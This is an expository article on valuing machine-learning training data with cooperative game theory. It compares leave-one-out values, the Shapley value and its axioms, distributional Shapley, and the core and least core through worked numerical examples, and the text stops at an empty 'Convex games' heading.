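# Shapley Values and the Core for Valuing Training Data in Machine Learning

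## Treating a training set as a cooperative game

Data valuation measures how much each part of a training set contributes to a machine-learning model's performance. A company that buys records from many suppliers might use it to decide what to pay each of them. An engineer might use it to find mislabeled examples or data the model doesn't need. Valuing a single example is difficult because the model's accuracy depends on all the data together, so the credit for that accuracy has to be divided among the examples.

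Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can achieve together and offers several ways to divide the proceeds. The Shapley value, proposed by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, gives each player an average of what that player adds to the groups it might join. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied it to training data under the name Data Shapley. In *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, Yan and Procaccia (2021) argued for the core, which requires that every group of players receive at least what it could obtain on its own. Both approaches first require describing the training set as a game.

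The setting is supervised learning, where each training point consists of an input and its correct output, or label. For example, the input might be a patient's medical history and the label whether the patient has heart disease. A learning algorithm takes the training points and returns a model that predicts the label from the input. A model can do well on its own training points by memorising them, so measuring how good it is requires labelled examples that were not used in training, called validation data. A performance score summarises the model's predictions on the validation data as a single number. The usual score is accuracy, the share of validation examples for which the model predicts the right label.

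### Players, coalitions and utility

A cooperative game consists of a finite set N of players and a function v that assigns a number to every subset of them. Each subset S is called a coalition, and v(S) represents what its members could get without the other players. For training data, the players are the training points, and v(S) is the validation score of the model that the algorithm produces from S alone. Wang, Yang and Jia (2021), in *Improving Cooperative Game Theory-Based Data Valuation via Data Utility Learning*, call v the data utility function. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) splits v into an algorithm that turns a subset into a model and a metric that turns the model into a number.

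By convention, the empty coalition has a utility of zero. Raw accuracy breaks this convention because an untrained model that guesses between two equally common labels is still right about half the time. Subtracting this baseline restores the convention and makes v(S) the gain in accuracy over the untrained model.

The basic quantity in everything that follows is the marginal contribution of a point i to a subset S that does not contain it:

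v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

This is the change in the score when i joins S. It can be negative, since a mislabeled point may lower the score.

The value of a subset of players is easier to measure for training data than for the traditional subjects of cooperative game theory. As Yan and Procaccia observe, nobody can find out which tasks half the employees of a company would have completed on their own. With a training set, anyone who has the algorithm can delete some points, train again and check the score. The difficulty is the number of subsets, which is 2 to the power n for n players.

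Ghorbani and Zou allow a player to be any source of data, not just a single training point. In one of their experiments, the players were 22 British health centres whose patients appear in the UK Biobank, a large medical research database. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of hospitals that pool their medical images to train one model. Companies with their own datasets could also be players. Utility is defined in the same way as for single points. In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026), the value of a coalition of data owners is the utility of their pooled data. Treating each source as one player makes the game much smaller. The 22 centres form about four million coalitions, while the 3,180 patients whose records Ghorbani and Zou used to predict colon cancer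 would form 2 to the power 3,180 if each were a separate player.

*A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) also counts input features among the possible players. Valuing features is easy to confuse with valuing data, since both use the same formula. SHAP, a widely used tool for explaining models, divides a single prediction among the features of the input, such as the pixels of a scan, whereas data valuation divides a model's performance among its training examples.

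### A value is relative

Ghorbani and Zou state explicitly that a data point has no universal value, because its value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance score and the rest of the training data. A point may matter more to a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, than to a neural network. A patient's record may help a model predict whether someone has heart disease but be much less useful for predicting the age at which the disease began.

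Perhaps the least intuitive part is that a dataset's value depends on the other data. Sim, Xu and Low, in *Data Valuation in Machine Learning*, treat this dependence as a property that a good method should have. If a second owner acquires a copy of one owner's unique dataset, the group can now do without the first owner's copy, so its value should fall relative to everyone else's data, even though its contents haven't changed.

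The choice of validation data also matters because it determines what counts as good performance. Sim and colleagues note that data owners may find it hard to agree on a validation set. Some methods avoid this problem by using a different utility function, such as how much the data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, but this can produce different values.

A good example can therefore have a low value if the training set already covers what it shows. A value is also not a price. Ghorbani and Zou say that their framework leaves out privacy and people's personal association with their data, and they do not propose paying people exactly the calculated values.

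### Leave-one-out values in a three-point example

A made-up example with three training points shows the main difficulties. Points A and B are near-duplicates, and C is different. A set's utility is the number of percentage points that training on it adds to an untrained model's accuracy. All three points together have a utility of 42, so if guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, training on all three gives 92 per cent.

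| Subset S | v(S) | Gain if A joins | Gain if B joins | Gain if C joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A | 10 | – | 2 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 2 | – | 30 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 30 | – |
| A, B | 12 | – | – | 30 |
| A, C | 40 | – | 2 | – |
| B, C | 40 | 2 | – | – |
| A, B, C | 42 | – | – | – |

The simplest way to value a point is to remove it from the full training set and see how much utility disappears. This is the leave-one-out value, v(N) − v(N without i). It is cheap by the standards of the field, since it takes one training run on the full set and one more for each point. In the example:

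- A: 42 − 40 = 2
- B: 42 − 40 = 2
- C: 42 − 12 = 30

These add up to 34, although the three points together achieved 42.

It helps to compare this with adding the points one at a time. In the order A, B, C the gains are 10, 2 and 30. They must sum to 42, because each gain starts from where the previous one stopped. The leave-one-out method instead credits every point as if it had arrived last, which cannot be true of all three at once. The missing 8 points are the difference between the 10 that A brings when it is the first of its kind and the 2 that it brings when B is already there. (The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over all the possible orders.)

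The more serious problem is that A and B each look almost worthless, because either can replace the other. Removing both lowers utility by 32, from 42 to 10. Someone who deleted both points because of their small values would therefore lose about three-quarters of what the model gained from training, and its accuracy would drop from 92 to 60 per cent. A's value also depends on whether B is present. If B had never been in the training set, A's leave-one-out value would have been 40 − 10 = 30, even though A itself would be the same.

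With exact copies the values can vanish altogether. Sim and colleagues illustrate this with nearest-neighbour classification, which labels a new input according to the training points most similar to it. When two owners hold the same dataset, removing either one leaves the predictions as they were, and both owners get zero. (Strictly, this is guaranteed only when the classifier consults a single neighbour. If it consults several, losing one copy can let a different point into the vote.)

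Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) tried a version with five neighbours on a small two-dimensional dataset in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*. Only three training points had non-zero leave-one-out values, and none did after the researchers duplicated every point. Most of the non-zero Shapley values stayed non-zero, as did most of the non-zero Banzhaf values, which average a point's marginal contributions with equal weight on every subset. This toy example has only two test points, so it can't show how often the problem arises in practice, but the mechanism does not depend on the dataset being small.

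*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) explains geometrically why duplicates add no value. It represents each training point by a vector and considers the part of that vector orthogonal to the span of the points already chosen. If those points include a duplicate, the orthogonal part is zero, and so is the marginal contribution. A point that overlaps only partly with them still has a nonzero orthogonal part.

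Even without duplicates, removing any one point from a large training set often has a negligible effect, as Zhang and colleagues also note. Accuracy measured on 1,000 validation examples can only change in steps of a tenth of a percentage point, so removing a point will often leave it unchanged.

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, mostly share this limitation because they usually approximate the leave-one-out value. They use derivatives to estimate the effect of removing a point without retraining the model.

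### Diminishing returns and synergy

Games differ in how a player's marginal contribution changes as the coalition grows. A game is submodular, or has diminishing returns, if a player never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. Han and colleagues write the condition as follows, for every player i and all coalitions S ⊆ T that do not contain i:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)

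Some measures of data are submodular by construction. One of them scores a subset by how well it represents the whole dataset, based on each data point's similarity to the closest member of the subset. A new member raises the score only for data points that don't already have a closer one, and there are fewer of these as the subset grows. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) adds that Shannon entropy, the standard measure of information, is also submodular. Such functions are useful in practice because choosing points greedily, always taking the one with the largest gain, is guaranteed to get close to the best possible subset of a given size. But *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that this guarantee applies to the chosen function, not to a model's accuracy on new data.

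Whether accuracy itself has diminishing returns is an empirical question. *One-Round Active Learning* (2021) measured a fixed data point's average marginal contribution to test accuracy as the set it joined grew. The contribution fell with size in every experiment, on both Iris, a small set of flower measurements, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This is decent evidence that accuracy tends to have diminishing returns, but it doesn't establish submodularity, which requires them for every point and every pair of nested subsets. The average contribution can fall while particular points continue to reinforce one another.

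The opposite case is a supermodular, or convex, game, where the inequality is reversed and players show synergy. *Cores of Convex Games* (Shapley, 1971) describes these as games in which the incentives for joining a coalition increase as the coalition grows. In lecture notes on that paper, Oyama (2023) proves that this is equivalent to requiring v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) for all coalitions S and T. Training data could also show synergy. A classifier trained only on photographs of cats cannot tell cats from dogs, so the first photograph of a dog makes all the earlier ones more useful.

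In the three-point example, A adds 10 on its own. It adds only 2 if B is already present, which is diminishing returns, but 30 if C is present instead, which is synergy. If both are present, A again adds 2. The game is therefore neither submodular nor convex, and there is no obvious reason to expect games built from real training sets to have either property.

This mixture also determines how the leave-one-out values go wrong. In a submodular game, each player adds at least as much when joining a smaller coalition as when joining last, so the leave-one-out values sum to at most v(N). In a convex game, they sum to at least v(N). With only A and C, each has a leave-one-out value of 30, so the values sum to 60 even though the two points together achieve 40. With all three points, the errors partly cancel. Adding the points in the order C, A, B gives gains of 10, 30 and 2, while their leave-one-out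 values are 30, 2 and 2. Compared with these gains, C gets 20 too much and A gets 28 too little, which leaves the total 8 short. Rescaling the values to sum to 42 would hide the shortfall, but A and B would still receive only about 2.5 each, or 5 together, although removing both lowers v by 32.

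## The Shapley value of a training point

Where leave-one-out values treat every training point as the last to arrive, the Shapley value averages over all the possible orders of arrival. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the calculation as a random line-up. Put the players in a random order, with every order equally likely, and work out how much player i adds on average to the players ahead. If P is the set of players ahead of i, the value φᵢ is

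φᵢ = the average of v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) over all n! orders

Two research groups applied this idea to machine-learning training data. Jia, Dao and colleagues, who wrote *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), were building a data market with a large US hospital. Patients would submit parts of their medical records, analysts would pay to train models on them, and the group needed a way to divide the payments among the patients. Ghorbani and Zou worked in parallel and published the conference paper *Data Shapley* (2019). Earlier researchers had already applied the Shapley value to personal data, but Jia and colleagues note that this earlier work used utility functions simple enough to give an exact formula. Real learning algorithms rarely allow one, so both groups spent much of their effort on estimation.

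### Averaging over orders and over subsets

The three-point example has six possible orders. A and B are the near-duplicates, and C is the different point.

| Order of arrival | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 2 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 2 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 9.33 | 9.33 | 23.33 |

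Every row sums to 42, so the averages do too.

Some of this work is redundant. A's gain depends on which points are ahead of it but not on how they are arranged, so the orders B, C, A and C, B, A must give A the same gain. Grouping the orders by the set of points ahead of i leads to the second definition:

φᵢ = the sum, over all S ⊆ N without i, of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] × 1/n × 1/(n−1 choose |S|)

Here |S| is the number of points in S, and (n−1 choose |S|) is the number of subsets of that size among the other n−1 points.

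The two definitions agree because the formula weights each subset S by the fraction of orders in which exactly its members come before i. The members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways and the points after i in (n−1−|S|)! ways. Multiplying these two numbers and dividing by n!, the number of possible orders, gives the weight in the formula, 1/n × 1/(n−1 choose |S|).

The weight also has a simple interpretation. A point is equally likely to land in each of the n positions, so each subset size gets a total weight of 1/n, and all subsets of the same size share that weight equally. The calculation therefore comes down to averaging the gains within each size and then averaging the results:

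- A: (10 + 16 + 2)/3 = 9.33, where 16 is the average of the 2 that A adds to B and the 30 that it adds to C
- B: the same, 9.33
- C: (10 + 30 + 30)/3 = 23.33

The Shapley value gives equal weight to each subset size, not to each subset. With 1,000 training points, the empty set alone counts as much as all the subsets of 500 points combined.

The leave-one-out values in this example were 2 for A, 2 for B and 30 for C. The Shapley values of A and B are more than four times as high, because each point gets some credit for the orders in which it comes before its near-duplicate. C's Shapley value is lower than 30 because C adds only 10 when it comes first.

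Shapley works through a market with the same structure. Each trader owns one left or one right glove. A pair is worth a dollar, and a single glove is worth nothing. Suppose there are two right gloves and one left glove. Removing either right glove loses nothing, so each has a leave-one-out value of zero. The Shapley value gives the owner of the left glove about 67 cents and each owner of a right glove about 17 cents. Shapley points out that pure competition would drive the price of right gloves to zero, whereas the Shapley value gives their owners some credit for their bargaining power.

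### Four axioms and one formula

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other formula meets certain basic requirements, or axioms. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, lists the four from Shapley's 1953 work. For training data they are:

- **Efficiency:** the values of all the points sum to v(N), the utility of the full training set.
- **Symmetry:** if two points add the same amount to every subset that contains neither of them, they have the same value.
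- **Null player:** a point that adds nothing to any subset has a value of zero.
- **Linearity:** if a utility function is a weighted sum of two others, each point's value is the same weighted sum of its values under those two.

Shapley assumed only additivity, the special case of linearity in which the two functions are added together, and this assumption is enough for the result.

The Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, which is easy to check. It is also the only value that does, which is surprising because only the null player axiom involves marginal contributions.

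The proof starts with simple games in which a subset has utility 1 if it contains every point in a fixed group R, and 0 otherwise. Points outside R never add anything, so their value is zero by the null player axiom. The members of R are interchangeable, so by symmetry they have equal values, and by efficiency these values sum to 1. Each member's value must therefore be 1/|R|, which follows without using linearity.

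Shapley observed that every game is a weighted sum of these simple games, so linearity extends the result to all games. If c(R) is the weight of the simple game for group R, the value of point i must be the sum of c(R)/|R| over all groups that contain i. Young (1982) writes the Shapley value in this form in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*.

In the three-point example, each weight is the part of a group's utility that the weights of the smaller groups inside it don't account for:

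- A, B and C alone: 10 each
- A and B: 12 − 20 = −8
- A and C: 40 − 20 = 20
- B and C: 40 − 20 = 20
- A, B and C: 42 − 62 = −20

A's value is then 10 − 8/2 + 20/2 − 20/3 = 9.33, as before. The −8 reflects the overlap between A and B, which they share equally. The two weights of 20 reflect the synergy of A with C and of B with C. Since A and B add much the same thing to C, these weights count most of that synergy twice, and the −20 for all three points removes the second count.

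Ghorbani and Zou list only three properties, leaving out efficiency. They state that these determine the value up to an arbitrary constant, and setting the constant to 1/n gives the formula above. But the three properties are not enough, because leave-one-out also satisfies them, and its values of 2, 2 and 30 are not a multiple of the Shapley values 9.33, 9.33 and 23.33. The error may come from different ways of counting the axioms. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, Shapley's original list also had three, but one covered both efficiency and the null player property.

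Kwon and Zou (2022), in *Beta Shapley*, drop the efficiency axiom. The remaining axioms allow every semivalue, meaning any weighted average of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on subset size. Their null player axiom is slightly stronger, requiring that a point that adds the same amount c to every subset have value c, which fixes the scale. The Shapley value puts equal weight on every subset size, while the leave-one-out value puts all the weight on the largest.

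### Should the values sum to the model's accuracy?

Symmetry and the null player axiom are fairly uncontroversial. The null player axiom will rarely apply to real data, because a point has to be useless to every subset. Even an exact copy of another point doesn't qualify if it would help when the original is absent. Symmetry has more consequences, such as giving A and B equal values even if B's supplier delivered its very similar point a year after A's supplier. A buyer who wants to reward the first supplier would need a different rule.

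Efficiency is more contested. It makes sense if v(N) is money because, as Jia and colleagues put it, a rational group would expect to distribute everything it earned together. Leave-one-out values would leave 8 of the 42 in the example undistributed.

If v(N) is accuracy, there is no money to divide. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, point out that utility in machine learning often has no direct link to money, and that many applications, such as finding bad data, use only the ranking of the values. Kwon and Zou add that multiplying all the values by a positive constant breaks efficiency but leaves the ranking unchanged.

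This is correct, but it only shows that the total doesn't matter for ranking. Efficiency also determines how much weight each subset size gets, and changing those weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose that, in a game with three points, one point adds 9 to the empty set, 5 on average to a single point and nothing to the other two together. Another point adds 2, 4 and 5 respectively. The first has the higher Shapley value, 4.67 against 3.67, but the lower leave-one-out value, 0 against 5. Anyone who drops efficiency therefore needs another reason to prefer the Shapley value to other semivalues, and noise in the utility function is a reason to prefer some of them instead.

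The convention that the empty set has zero utility also affects the total to be divided, because the gains in each order sum to v(N) − v(∅). Kwon and Zou instead set v(∅) to the performance of the best constant prediction. If nine out of ten validation patients are healthy, predicting "healthy" for everyone is right 90 per cent of the time, so a model with 92 per cent accuracy leaves only two percentage points to divide among the training points.

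Raising v(∅) lowers every point's value by the increase divided by n. This doesn't change the ranking, but values close to zero can change sign. The shift matters even for a large training set, because the average value, (v(N) − v(∅))/n, is also small.

### The dispute over linearity

Linearity is the hardest axiom to defend on grounds of fairness. Serrano says additivity has the least normative content of the four axioms and mainly keeps the calculation simple.

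Ghorbani and Zou defend additivity by noting that a model's performance score is typically a sum over test points. If a training point is worth one amount for predicting the first test point and another for predicting the second, it seems natural that its value for predicting both should be the sum. Jia and colleagues make a similar argument about data used in several applications. With additivity, each application's values can be calculated separately and then added.

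Yan and Procaccia object that nobody has to split up the test set. One can define a single game whose utility is accuracy on the whole test set, so there are no separate scores to add.

In other words, the analyst can avoid the problem that linearity solves by not splitting the test set. This objection seems right, and the case for linearity is weaker still for scores that aren't sums over test points, such as the F1 score, which combines two error rates in a ratio. But the objection doesn't cover cases where someone does split the test set. Suppose a hospital tests a model on two wards. Without linearity, the values for the wards may not add up to the values for the hospital, so a data supplier could gain or lose depending on whether the hospital calculates values ward by ward or all at once.

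The bigger difficulty is that the other three axioms barely constrain the values in a single game. In the example, they require only that A and B get the same value and that all three values sum to 42. Giving all 42 to C would satisfy them, and so would giving 21 each to A and B and nothing to C. The axioms can single out 9.33 only if something connects this game to other games.

Those other games don't have to come from separate test points. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proves that for uniqueness it is enough to apply the axioms to the subgames of v and the games formed by adding and subtracting them. A subgame is the same game with only some of the players, which for training data means the same algorithm and test set with a smaller training set. The argument still relies on additivity.

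Young replaces the linearity and null player axioms with strong monotonicity, which requires a player's value to be at least as high in one game as in another if the player's marginal contribution to every subset is at least as high. For example, if an engineer switches learning algorithms and a patient's record then adds at least as much to every subset as it did before, the record's value shouldn't fall. Young proves that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric value with this property, so linearity follows from these axioms.

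This is a much better argument than the one about test points, because strong monotonicity is a plausible requirement in its own right. It also makes the disagreement clearer. The proof only uses the assumption that a player's value depends on that player's own marginal contributions, so any other efficient and symmetric value must sometimes depend on something else. Yan and Procaccia's candidate is what groups could achieve on their own. In the example, A and C together receive 32.67, although they would reach 40 without B.

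### Negative values and payments

A point with a negative Shapley value lowers the model's score, on average, when it joins the points ahead of it. Suppose the example also contained a mislabeled point D that reduced the utility of any subset it joined by 6. D's value would be −6, and the other values would stay the same. The full set's utility would fall from 42 to 36, but A, B and C would still receive 42 in total.

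This also shows that "efficiency" is a slightly misleading name, as Serrano notes of the axiom in general. The axiom ensures that the values add up to v(N), but not that N is the best set to use, and here training without D would work better.

The sign of a point's Shapley value does not reliably indicate whether deleting the point would improve the model, because the Shapley value averages the leave-one-out value with the point's effect on smaller sets. For example, if one of three training points adds 5 to the empty set, 2 on average to a single point and −1 to the other two, its Shapley value is 2, yet deleting it would improve the final model.

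A negative value does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong with the data. When Ghorbani and Zou valued the 22 British health centres, Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the whole population, but in Nottingham the ages of the diagnosed and healthy patients did not differ significantly. They suggest that this unusual pattern explains the negative value. This is a reasonable hypothesis, though a single centre also has fewer patients, which makes a difference harder to detect.

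In another experiment, they valued photographs of faces for training a gender classifier. Only 21 per cent of the people in the training photographs were women, while the test photographs were balanced by sex and skin colour. Every photograph with a negative value showed a man, probably because the training set had too many photographs of men for that test.

Negative values are awkward for payments, since the supplier of D would apparently owe money for taking part. Ghorbani and Zou, however, don't intend the values as exact payments and consider Data Shapley more useful for quantitative insight. They describe their three properties as a reasonable starting point and accept that some applications may need others. The best argument for the efficiency axiom is that a group should pay out everything it has earned, and that argument is much weaker if the values are not meant as payments.

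### Valuing a point against a distribution

Shapley values also depend on the rest of the training set. Without B, A's value would be (10 + 30)/2 = 20 instead of 9.33. This dependence is reasonable for dividing the credit for an existing model, but it is a problem for someone who wants to sell A. The seller may calculate a high value using their own data, while a buyer with different data finds that A is worth much less. Adding a point to a dataset also means, in principle, recalculating the values of all the others.

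Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, propose valuing a point relative to the distribution the data come from. The distributional Shapley value of a point z is its average Shapley value in a set of m points, taken over random draws of the other m − 1 points from that distribution. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) treats the ordinary Data Shapley value as a random variable whose expectation is the distributional value.

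The distributional value is defined as an average of averages, but Ghorbani and colleagues prove that it equals the expected gain from adding z to a random sample whose size is equally likely to be any number from 0 to m − 1. This holds because any subset of a given size, taken from independently drawn points, is itself an independent sample of that size, so there is no need to construct a full dataset and then go through its subsets.

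For some problems this leads to an exact formula. Suppose the task is to estimate the mean of a distribution, and the utility is higher the closer the sample's average is to the true mean. A point's value is then an equal share of the expected utility plus an adjustment, which is positive if the point's squared distance from the true mean is smaller than that of a typical draw and negative if it is larger.

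If replacing a training point with a nearby one changes the utility only slightly, similar points also get similar values, and a small change in the distribution changes the values only slightly. This gives buyers and sellers with similar data some assurance that they will agree on values, which the ordinary Shapley value does not provide.

They still have to agree on the algorithm, the performance score and m. The choice of m matters because individual values typically fall roughly in inverse proportion to the dataset's size, so a buyer with a hundred records should expect very different values from one with a hundred thousand.

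A's distributional value is the same whether or not B is in the actual training set, so you cannot tell from it that this set contains two near-duplicates. Efficiency also holds only in expectation over random datasets. The distributional value is therefore better suited to setting a price in advance than to dividing the credit for an existing model.

Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, consider a different source of randomness, in which each participant has a separate distribution. Their example is a market where hospitals provide a random batch of 500 patient records per query. A hospital's Shapley value changes from one batch to the next, so they estimate its variance as well as its expectation. In a worked example with three providers and two draws, the first provider's estimated value is 2.5 and then 2.0, while the third's is 4.5 and then 2.5. The third provider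 contributes more on average, but a buyer who saw only one draw could be quite wrong about how much.

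## The core and the least core

In the three-point example, the Shapley value gives A and C less than they could achieve together without B. If A and C came from two sellers, those sellers could reasonably object to sharing the proceeds with B's seller. The core is the set of divisions that give every group at least what it could achieve on its own. Yan and Procaccia trace the idea to Edgeworth's 1881 work on markets, and game theorists gave it its modern form in the 1950s.

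A division gives each player i a value xᵢ, and these values sum to v(N). It belongs to the core if every coalition receives at least its own utility:

the sum of xᵢ over the members of S ≥ v(S), for every S ⊆ N

A coalition's deficit is v(S) minus the total value assigned to its members, so no coalition has a positive deficit under a division in the core. The core can contain many divisions, exactly one, or none.

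The definition also limits each player's value. The players other than i must together receive at least v(N without i), so i can receive at most v(N) − v(N without i), which is its leave-one-out value. The objection that leave-one-out values are too low for redundant points therefore applies to the core as well. If removing one of two exact copies leaves the utility unchanged, neither copy can receive more than zero.

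### An empty core and the least core

In the example, A has a utility of 10 on its own, so it must receive at least 10. B and C have a utility of 40 together, which leaves at most 2 of the 42 for A. No division meets both requirements, so the core is empty.

The least core relaxes every requirement by the same amount e and makes e as small as possible. It is the set of solutions to a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear:

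minimise e, subject to

- the sum of xᵢ over N = v(N)
- the sum of xᵢ over S, plus e, ≥ v(S), for every S ⊆ N

The smallest possible e is written e*. It can't be negative here, because the constraint for S = N reduces to e ≥ 0. The core is non-empty exactly when e* = 0, and the least core is then the core itself. The program has one constraint per coalition, so it is far too big to solve directly for large training sets.

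In this example, adding the constraint for A to the constraint for B and C gives 42 + 2e ≥ 50, so e is at least 4. If e = 4, A must receive at least 6, and B and C together must receive at least 36. These minimums add up to the full 42, so A receives exactly 6. The same argument gives B exactly 6, which leaves 30 for C. This division satisfies all the other constraints, so e* = 4 and (6, 6, 30) is the only member of the least core.

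| Coalition | Utility | Shapley total | Shapley deficit | Least-core total | Least-core deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.33 | 0.67 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 9.33 | 0.67 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 23.33 | −13.33 | 30 | −20 |
| A, B | 12 | 18.67 | −6.67 | 12 | 0 |
| A, C | 40 | 32.67 | 7.33 | 36 | 4 |
| B, C | 40 | 32.67 | 7.33 | 36 | 4 |
| A, B, C | 42 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 0 |

The least core lowers the largest deficit from 7.33 to 4 by moving 6.67 from the near-duplicates, A and B, to C. A and B each receive less than under the Shapley value. Together they receive 12, although deleting both would lower the model's performance by 32.

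Yan and Procaccia describe e* as a subsidy. If every coalition received an extra 4, none would have a reason to leave. One can also read e* as a penalty for leaving. The division (6, 6, 30) is stable if any group that breaks away faces a penalty of at least 4.

Definitions differ on whether values may be negative. Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, require every value to be at least zero, whereas Yan and Procaccia's linear program does not. The difference matters for bad data. Suppose the example also includes a mislabeled point D, which lowers the utility of any set it joins by 6. Without the restriction, the least core gives D a value of −6 and leaves the other values and e* unchanged. With it, D receives 0, C still receives 30, A and B fall to 3 each, and e* rises to 7. The restriction therefore raises the harmful point's value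 by lowering the values of two useful ones. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), who repeated Yan and Procaccia's experiments in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, report that the original code included the restriction, although the published program doesn't.

### Why redundant data usually empty the core

An allocation in the core must give every player at least the utility it achieves alone, so the core is empty whenever these individual utilities sum to more than v(N). For example, the core is empty for three near-duplicates that each achieve a utility of 10 alone but only 12 together.

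With real training points, the result of this test depends heavily on the baseline. A classifier trained on one example has seen only one label, so it will usually do no better than guessing. Yan and Procaccia, however, use accuracy itself as the utility, set only the empty set to zero, and assume that any non-empty set has an accuracy of at least 1/m when there are m labels. With two labels and 200 training points, the individual utilities then sum to at least 100, while v(N) is at most 1. The core is therefore empty whatever the data, and e* is at least 0.495. Subtracting the accuracy of guessing removes this effect.

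When data is redundant, the core is usually empty even with a sensible baseline, because the same argument applies to any split of the players into separate groups. Suppose the full training set gains 42 percentage points and each of two random halves gains 40. A division in the core would have to give the halves at least 80 in total, but only 42 is available, so the core is empty and e* is at least (80 − 42)/2 = 19. If each of ten random tenths gains 35, e* is at least (350 − 42)/10 = 30.8. The average tenth receives only 4.2, so some tenth must receive at least 30.8 less than it gains alone. The least core still contains the least unstable divisions, but they aren't very stable when data is this redundant.

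Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026) remark in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* that the core is rarely non-empty, and a footnote gives the rule for utilities that are either 0 or 1. If v(N) = 1, the core is non-empty only if some player is indispensable, meaning that no coalition succeeds without that player. When there is such a player, giving them everything is in the core. Otherwise, for each player, some coalition succeeds without them and must receive the whole 1, which leaves that player nothing. Every player would then receive nothing, but the values must sum to 1.

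Harris and colleagues study how to divide credit among the people who wrote the web pages that a language model uses to answer a question. A set of documents has a utility of 1 if the model can answer from those documents alone. When two documents each contain the answer, neither is indispensable and e* is at least 0.5. In experiments with 32 documents per question, the methods that searched random coalitions left deficits of about 0.64 on one dataset and 0.47 on another, out of a total reward of 1, at the 99th percentile of a held-out sample of coalitions.

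Now suppose that any working model needs C plus either A or B. C could be the only photograph of a dog, and A and B two interchangeable photographs of cats. C is indispensable, so the core is non-empty. A and C together must receive the whole 1, which leaves nothing for B, and so must B and C, which leaves nothing for A. The core therefore gives C everything, while the Shapley value gives C 2/3 and A and B 1/6 each. This is Shapley's glove market again, with C as the only left glove, and the core division matches the outcome of pure competition.

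Checking for indispensable players tests for an empty core only when utilities are yes/no, and comparing separate groups can miss an empty core. Suppose three data points achieve 0 individually, 40 in any pair and 42 together. No split into separate groups adds up to more than 42, yet the core is empty. A core allocation must give each pair at least 40, so the three pairs' totals must add up to at least 120. But each point belongs to two pairs, so those totals add up to only 2 × 42 = 84.

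The Bondareva–Shapley theorem gives a condition for the core of any game to be non-empty. Each player has one unit of time to divide among coalitions, and each coalition earns its utility multiplied by the time its members all spend in it together. The core is non-empty exactly when no division of time earns more than v(N) in total. In the game with three pairs, each player can spend half the time in each of two pairs, which earns 60 in total. In the original example, A can spend all its time alone while B and C spend theirs together, which earns 50.

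The same idea gives e*. Harris and colleagues show, by linear-programming duality and for v(N) = 1, that e* is the largest possible value of

the average of v(S) − μ × v(N)

over all ways of drawing a coalition at random that include every player with the same probability μ. In the original example, the worst case is to draw A half the time and the pair B, C the other half. The average utility is 25 and μ is 1/2, so e* = 25 − 21 = 4, as before.

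### Choosing one division from many

The least core often contains more than one division, but ranking training points or paying for them requires a single set of values. For example, if two players achieve nothing alone and 4 together, any split of the 4 between them is in the core, even (4, 0). Yan and Procaccia choose the member of the least core with the smallest sum of squared values and call it the egalitarian least core. Because all divisions have the same total, this is also the one closest to an equal split. In the example, it is (2, 2).

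The egalitarian least core satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, but not linearity. Yan and Procaccia point out that a weaker form of additivity still holds. If one division has deficits of at most e₁ in one game and another has deficits of at most e₂ in a second game, their sum has deficits of at most e₁ + e₂ in the combined game. A hospital could therefore add values from separate wards and still bound the largest deficit, though the sum might not be in the least core of the combined game.

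The nucleolus, which Schmeidler introduced in 1969, is an older way to choose an allocation from the least core. It makes the largest deficit as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on through all the coalitions, so it is the more natural choice for someone who cares about coalitions other than the worst-treated. There is always exactly one nucleolus, and it always belongs to the least core. Yan and Procaccia recommend against it mainly because they prove that even approximating it can require evaluating exponentially many coalitions.

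In the original three-point example, both rules give (6, 6, 30) because the least core has no other member. They can differ when it has more than one. Suppose player 1 achieves nothing alone, player 2 achieves 2 alone, and together they achieve 4. The core contains every division that gives player 1 between 0 and 2. The egalitarian choice is (2, 2), with a sum of squares of 8, which gives player 1 the entire gain from working together and player 2 only what it could achieve alone. The nucleolus is (1, 3), which gives each player 1 more than it could achieve alone.

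### Convex games

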